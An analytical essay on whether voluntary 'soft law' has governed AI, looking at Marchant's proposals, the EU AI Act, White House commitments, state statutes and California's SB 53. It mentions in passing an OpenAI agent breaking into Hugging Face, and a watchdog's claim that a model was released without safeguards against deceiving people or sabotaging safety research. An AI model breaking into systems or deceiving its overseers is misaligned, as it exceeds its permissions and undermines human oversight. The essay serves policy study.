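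Most of the incentives were already in the 2019 essay. The main change is that Soft Law 2.0 asks the people who write the codes to plan for them from the start, whereas the essay mostly asked insurers, funders and others to attach consequences to existing codes. Planning ahead seems sensible, but it gives a company that wants a vague code no new reason to write a strict one. The database suggests that many code writers were content to leave enforcement out, at least in public.

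### Sceptics and the project's funding

Two special issues of IEEE journals in 2021 completed the third stage. Their editors, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), report that the Charles Koch Foundation funded the project behind them. The foundation had also paid for the *Jurimetrics* work. Charles Koch is an American industrialist who has long supported campaigns against government regulation. Two contributors who worked at the Charles Koch Institute proposed binding law for governments' use of facial recognition and soft law for commercial uses.

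Marchant held his basic position long before this project, so the funding does not explain it. The Department of Energy had supported his nanotechnology research, and the National Science Foundation funded the work behind the 2011 book, according to ASU News' *Professors co-edit book about lag between technology development, oversight*. The 30% figure also would not have helped a funder who wanted to promote soft law. The money may still have influenced the choice of questions, since the project studied how to improve soft law in much more detail than whether a statute would have dealt better with the same risk.

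The editors, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael, called soft law "an interim solution" in their introduction to one of the issues, and in the other they wrote that soft law alone could not solve every governance problem. They did not present it as a replacement for regulation.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, contributed an article with a more sceptical title, "Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law", to Technology and Society's *Special Issue on Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The carousel presumably refers to principles that keep going round without leading to binding rules. Wendell Wallach raised a related concern in the podcast, asking whether companies might use soft law, or the illusion of it, to prevent effective regulation. Marchant answered "absolutely" and said this was why programmes needed ways of proving that companies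 followed them.

Marchant gave sceptics a fuller answer in his September 2021 Carnegie Council article. He accepted that large technology companies were hard to trust to regulate themselves, but said that other kinds of soft law could "have more teeth", as the stem cell guidelines did. He argued that programmes worked better when they had credible indirect enforcement and people saw them as legitimate. He adapted Churchill's remark about democracy to suggest that soft law might be the worst form of governance except for all the others.

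This is a good answer to people who think soft law means only self-regulation, but a weaker one to Nemitz's worry that codes delay legislation. Better enforcement makes a code more credible, which could also make it a better argument against passing a law. The video game ratings are an awkward example here because the industry created them to head off legislation. They were a success if lawmakers only wanted games labelled, but at best a partial one if lawmakers also wanted public control over the labels.

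Soft law can also lead to regulation, as Marchant had said in 2010. Emile Loza de Siles, another contributor to the IEEE issues, described how a voluntary cybersecurity framework written by a government body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became the basis for binding requirements in several federal agencies. The video game industry, by contrast, wrote its own ratings. The motives of whoever writes the soft law may matter a good deal, though two cases are too few to say how much.

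### Asking states for a liability shield

In the recent article *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, Marchant and Jordan Buckwald propose that state legislatures provide an incentive themselves, by giving a liability shield to AI systems that conform to recognised, comprehensive risk management standards. Developers would get some protection from lawsuits, and the state would not have to write its own technical rules. Marchant and Buckwald discuss drawbacks, but conclude that the model is a simple, positive step that would encourage innovation and protect citizens.

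A risk management standard mainly covers procedures, so Larkfield could conform and still sell a robot that falls downstairs. If the shield were complete, the injured man might get nothing. A partial shield would leave him some chance of compensation, but it would reward Larkfield less for following the standard. Someone would also have to decide whether the system really conformed, so part of the legal argument might shift to that question.

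The proposed shield would need a statute, whereas most of the indirect enforcement in the 2019 essay could operate without new legislation. It would be an unusual way to harden soft law, because the standard would remain voluntary but following it would have a definite legal effect. Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations* describes the various forms in which some states have already written voluntary AI standards into law.

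Marchant's explanation for the gap has also changed. In 2019 he emphasised that AI was too varied and fast-moving for traditional regulation. He and Buckwald now start from a political problem: the federal government is not regulating AI, and it threatens to override the laws of states that do or to restrict those states' funding. They also worry that different state rules would impede innovation and harm national security. Some of this was already in the essay's remarks about international competition, but political decisions are now much more central to the argument.

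Like Marchant, Mueller and Yoo (2026) describe private rules as a compromise. Their *Private Standards-Based Approach to AI Governance* calls private standards the most promising "second-best" approach where practical constraints rule out the ideal one. If those constraints are partly political, however, a liability shield could strengthen them, because companies protected from lawsuits would have a reason to defend that protection against a later, stricter law.

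## Did events follow the essay's predictions?

Marchant expected comprehensive AI regulation to take some time. By December 2026 the European Union had a comprehensive law, but the United States still did not. He also thought soft law would be weak where nobody enforced it, and at that date outsiders often could not tell whether companies had kept their voluntary commitments. Finally, he expected some soft law to become binding law. Several American states had by then written soft law into statutes, though some of those statutes require little of companies.

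### Europe's comprehensive law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, three years after promising guidelines instead of new regulation. The Act covers AI across industries, and no disaster prompted it. The final version came out in July 2024, five and a half years after Marchant's essay. That is about the longest period "the next few years" can reasonably mean, so Marchant was roughly right about the timing. His reasons hold up less well. He thought AI was too varied for traditional regulation and that governments would not want to burden their own industries, but the EU went ahead anyway.

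The Act deals with the variety by sorting AI systems according to risk. It bans some uses, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones and leaves most of the rest alone. During negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter to the Commission's proposal on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. This is an example of the pacing problem, since the technology advanced faster than the draft, but the legislators updated the text before adopting it.

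The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page give these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
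| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The EU postponed the two high-risk dates in a 2026 amendment, partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

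The legislature finished first in this case, which counts against Marchant's claim that standards bodies can move faster than governments. The comparison is a little unfair, because people argue harder over a standard that has legal consequences. But Marchant wants courts and state legislatures to give private standards more legal consequences, so similar arguments would probably slow those standards too.

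Critics of the Act think the delay solved little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and that the amendment mostly gave the EU more time.

Soft law also still has a role under the Act. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It directs their developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following it does not give them the presumption of compliance.

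The Act also grew partly out of soft law. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces its requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. If that is right, the guidelines contributed to a statute, although Nemitz had feared that ethics codes would prevent one. They may still have delayed the Act, and we cannot know what the Commission would have done without them.

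China moved faster in some areas. Pasqua lists binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms from 2021, only two years after the essay, and on public-facing generative AI from 2023. But these rules cover particular kinds of AI, and Marchant had allowed for piecemeal regulation. India and Australia still rely mainly on voluntary frameworks.

### Voluntary schemes in the United States

The United States fits the prediction much better. Nearly eight years after the essay, it has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and the federal government has responded to more capable models mostly with new voluntary schemes.

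The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, created one of these schemes in June. It required agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

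Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that leading AI companies had agreed to the resulting framework at a White House meeting in August, but that the government did not publish it. Advocacy groups were still asking for the text on 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The secrecy matters for Marchant's remedy because an insurer can't require a company to follow a framework the insurer has never seen, and a jury can't compare the company's conduct with it.

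The White House added a second scheme on 29 September, when six companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and called it "a start".

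The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Jerusalem Post published the Reuters report of the meeting as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company is supposed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

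These promises are more specific than most of the principles Marchant described in 2019. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor if the company names the auditor. But the companies set their own internal standards, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord is also relevant to Marchant's exception for disasters. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Those failures led to another voluntary agreement instead of drastic regulation, though they may not have been bad enough to count as a disaster.

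Congress may yet do more. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That month Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

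In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge that there were three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest towards licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the voluntary review is less optional in practice than on paper.

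None of the three bills has become law. Even if one did, it would cover only the most advanced models, so Marchant could still say that Congress had not regulated AI comprehensively.

### Did companies keep commitments that nobody enforced?

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limitations. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) describes the commitments as lasting until regulations cover substantially the same issues, which is very close to Marchant's idea of soft law as a stopgap.

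Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded in the commitments' own language. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed about 76% of the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements, many of which came from vague wording in the commitments.

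The average score was 53.3%, or 54% in the paper's abstract. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13.3%. Companies did particularly badly on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but this is arithmetically impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none earned full marks, as the paper also reports.)

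These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ greatly from what they did. The companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. They also have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so the 17% probably understates how well they protect their models.

Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92.2% for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content, but half of them made no audio or visual models and so had nothing to watermark. The eight that made such models averaged 83.9%. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

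The individual indicators are more informative than the average. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. This fits Marchant's later point that companies follow guidelines when they benefit from doing so. It is imperfect evidence, because some of these practices are much easier to document than others.

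The study cannot establish how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers were already doing things that fitted the commitments. The study also did not compare the signers with companies under a binding rule, so it cannot show that enforcement would have raised the scores.

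The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House support Marchant's complaint that vague wording makes compliance hard to measure. The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments, and more than a year later outside researchers had to decide for themselves what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments, tailored to different kinds of company, and public reports on what each company has done. A report six months after signing would take little effort, and insurers and courts could use it.

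### Voluntary standards in state law

State legislatures have started to harden soft law by referring to voluntary standards in their statutes. The best-known of these standards is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which helps organisations identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Future of Privacy Forum describes four main approaches:

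| State | What the law does with voluntary standards |
|---|---|
| Texas | Gives companies an affirmative defence if they follow NIST's framework or another recognised one |
| Colorado (original 2024 act) | Requires companies that use AI systems to have a risk programme aligned with a recognised framework, and gives a defence against suits by the attorney general |
| California | Requires frontier developers to disclose whether, and how far, they use recognised standards and best practices |
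| New York | Requires developers to disclose how they handle outside standards |

Texas's affirmative defence comes closest to the liability shield that Marchant and Buckwald propose, because it lets a company avoid liability even if the accusations against it are true. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further and protect companies from product liability suits. To qualify, developers would have to test their systems in line with industry best practice and send the attorney general a data sheet covering known risks and test results. That would partly address the worry that good paperwork could earn a company protection for a bad product, since someone outside the company would see the test results.

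California and New York require less, since a developer could apparently satisfy either state's disclosure rule by explaining that it follows very few outside standards. An injured person's lawyer might still use the disclosure to show a jury which standards the company chose to ignore.

Colorado's original act was the only one of the four to require alignment with a framework, and this shift from soft to hard law may not be permanent. A state working group later proposed revisions that would remove the act's references to outside standards. State laws also face pressure from a December 2025 executive order that, Pasqua notes, seeks to limit states' authority over AI.

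### OpenAI and its own safety framework

California's law, SB 53, also gives legal force to another kind of soft law, the safety policies that companies write for themselves. Since January 2026, large AI developers have had to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines these as risks of incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance, and fines could reach millions of dollars.

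The first public dispute came within weeks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the extra safeguards that the framework required to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

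OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had given this reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. It said that indirect tests and its internal experts had found no such autonomy, though it admitted that it could not measure autonomy definitively.

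The Midas Project answered that the tests couldn't rule out autonomy and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI's reading may be correct, but the dispute shows a problem that can arise when a statute enforces a document that the regulated company wrote. If vague wording protects the company, its lawyers will want more of it in the next version. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, considers the law's demands very low because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. SB 53 does improve on deception law in one respect, because a large developer cannot avoid liability by promising nothing.

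### Why one framework hardened and another did not

In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu (2026) compares two older voluntary schemes to explain when soft law becomes hard law. The successful one is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which Loza de Siles had also used as an example.

NIST published its cybersecurity framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance, following a 2013 executive order. Federal agencies already had information security officers and yearly audits by inspectors. In 2016 the government reorganized the audit questions around the framework's five functions, so agencies were preparing for it before they had to use it. A second executive order made it mandatory for them in 2017. Agencies had 90 days to report on how they were implementing it, and those that did badly risked losing part of their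 technology budgets.

The framework then spread through government contracts, and many private companies adopted it. Ohio, Utah and several other states gave organisations a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes followed the framework or a similar standard.

The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights failed. The Obama administration published it in 2012 as a voluntary code with seven rights over personal data, and intended from the start to turn it into law. A 2015 draft bill would have let the FTC enforce the code, but the bill found no sponsors in Congress. Industry said it would hold back innovation, while consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws.

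Liu argues that the outcomes differed because the government had power over the organisations it wanted to change in cybersecurity but not in privacy. It could cut an agency's budget, but it did not fund Google or buy much from Facebook, so the privacy code needed a statute. Liu thinks AI is more like cybersecurity because the government is already a major customer for AI and could make compliance a condition of its contracts.

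The explanation is plausible, but the success was narrower than the comparison suggests. The framework became compulsory for agencies that already answered to the president but remains voluntary for most private infrastructure. Government contracts might also miss some of the most serious risks from AI. For example, a contract would have covered the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face only if its conditions applied to the company's internal testing as well as to the product on sale.

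Besides contracts, legislatures can harden soft law by passing statutes, as the EU and California did. This is more difficult in a divided Congress. None of the three frontier bills would override stronger state laws, so they avoid one of the objections that defeated the privacy bill. That may win over consumer groups, but it gives AI companies more reason to resist, since they would have to follow both federal and state rules.
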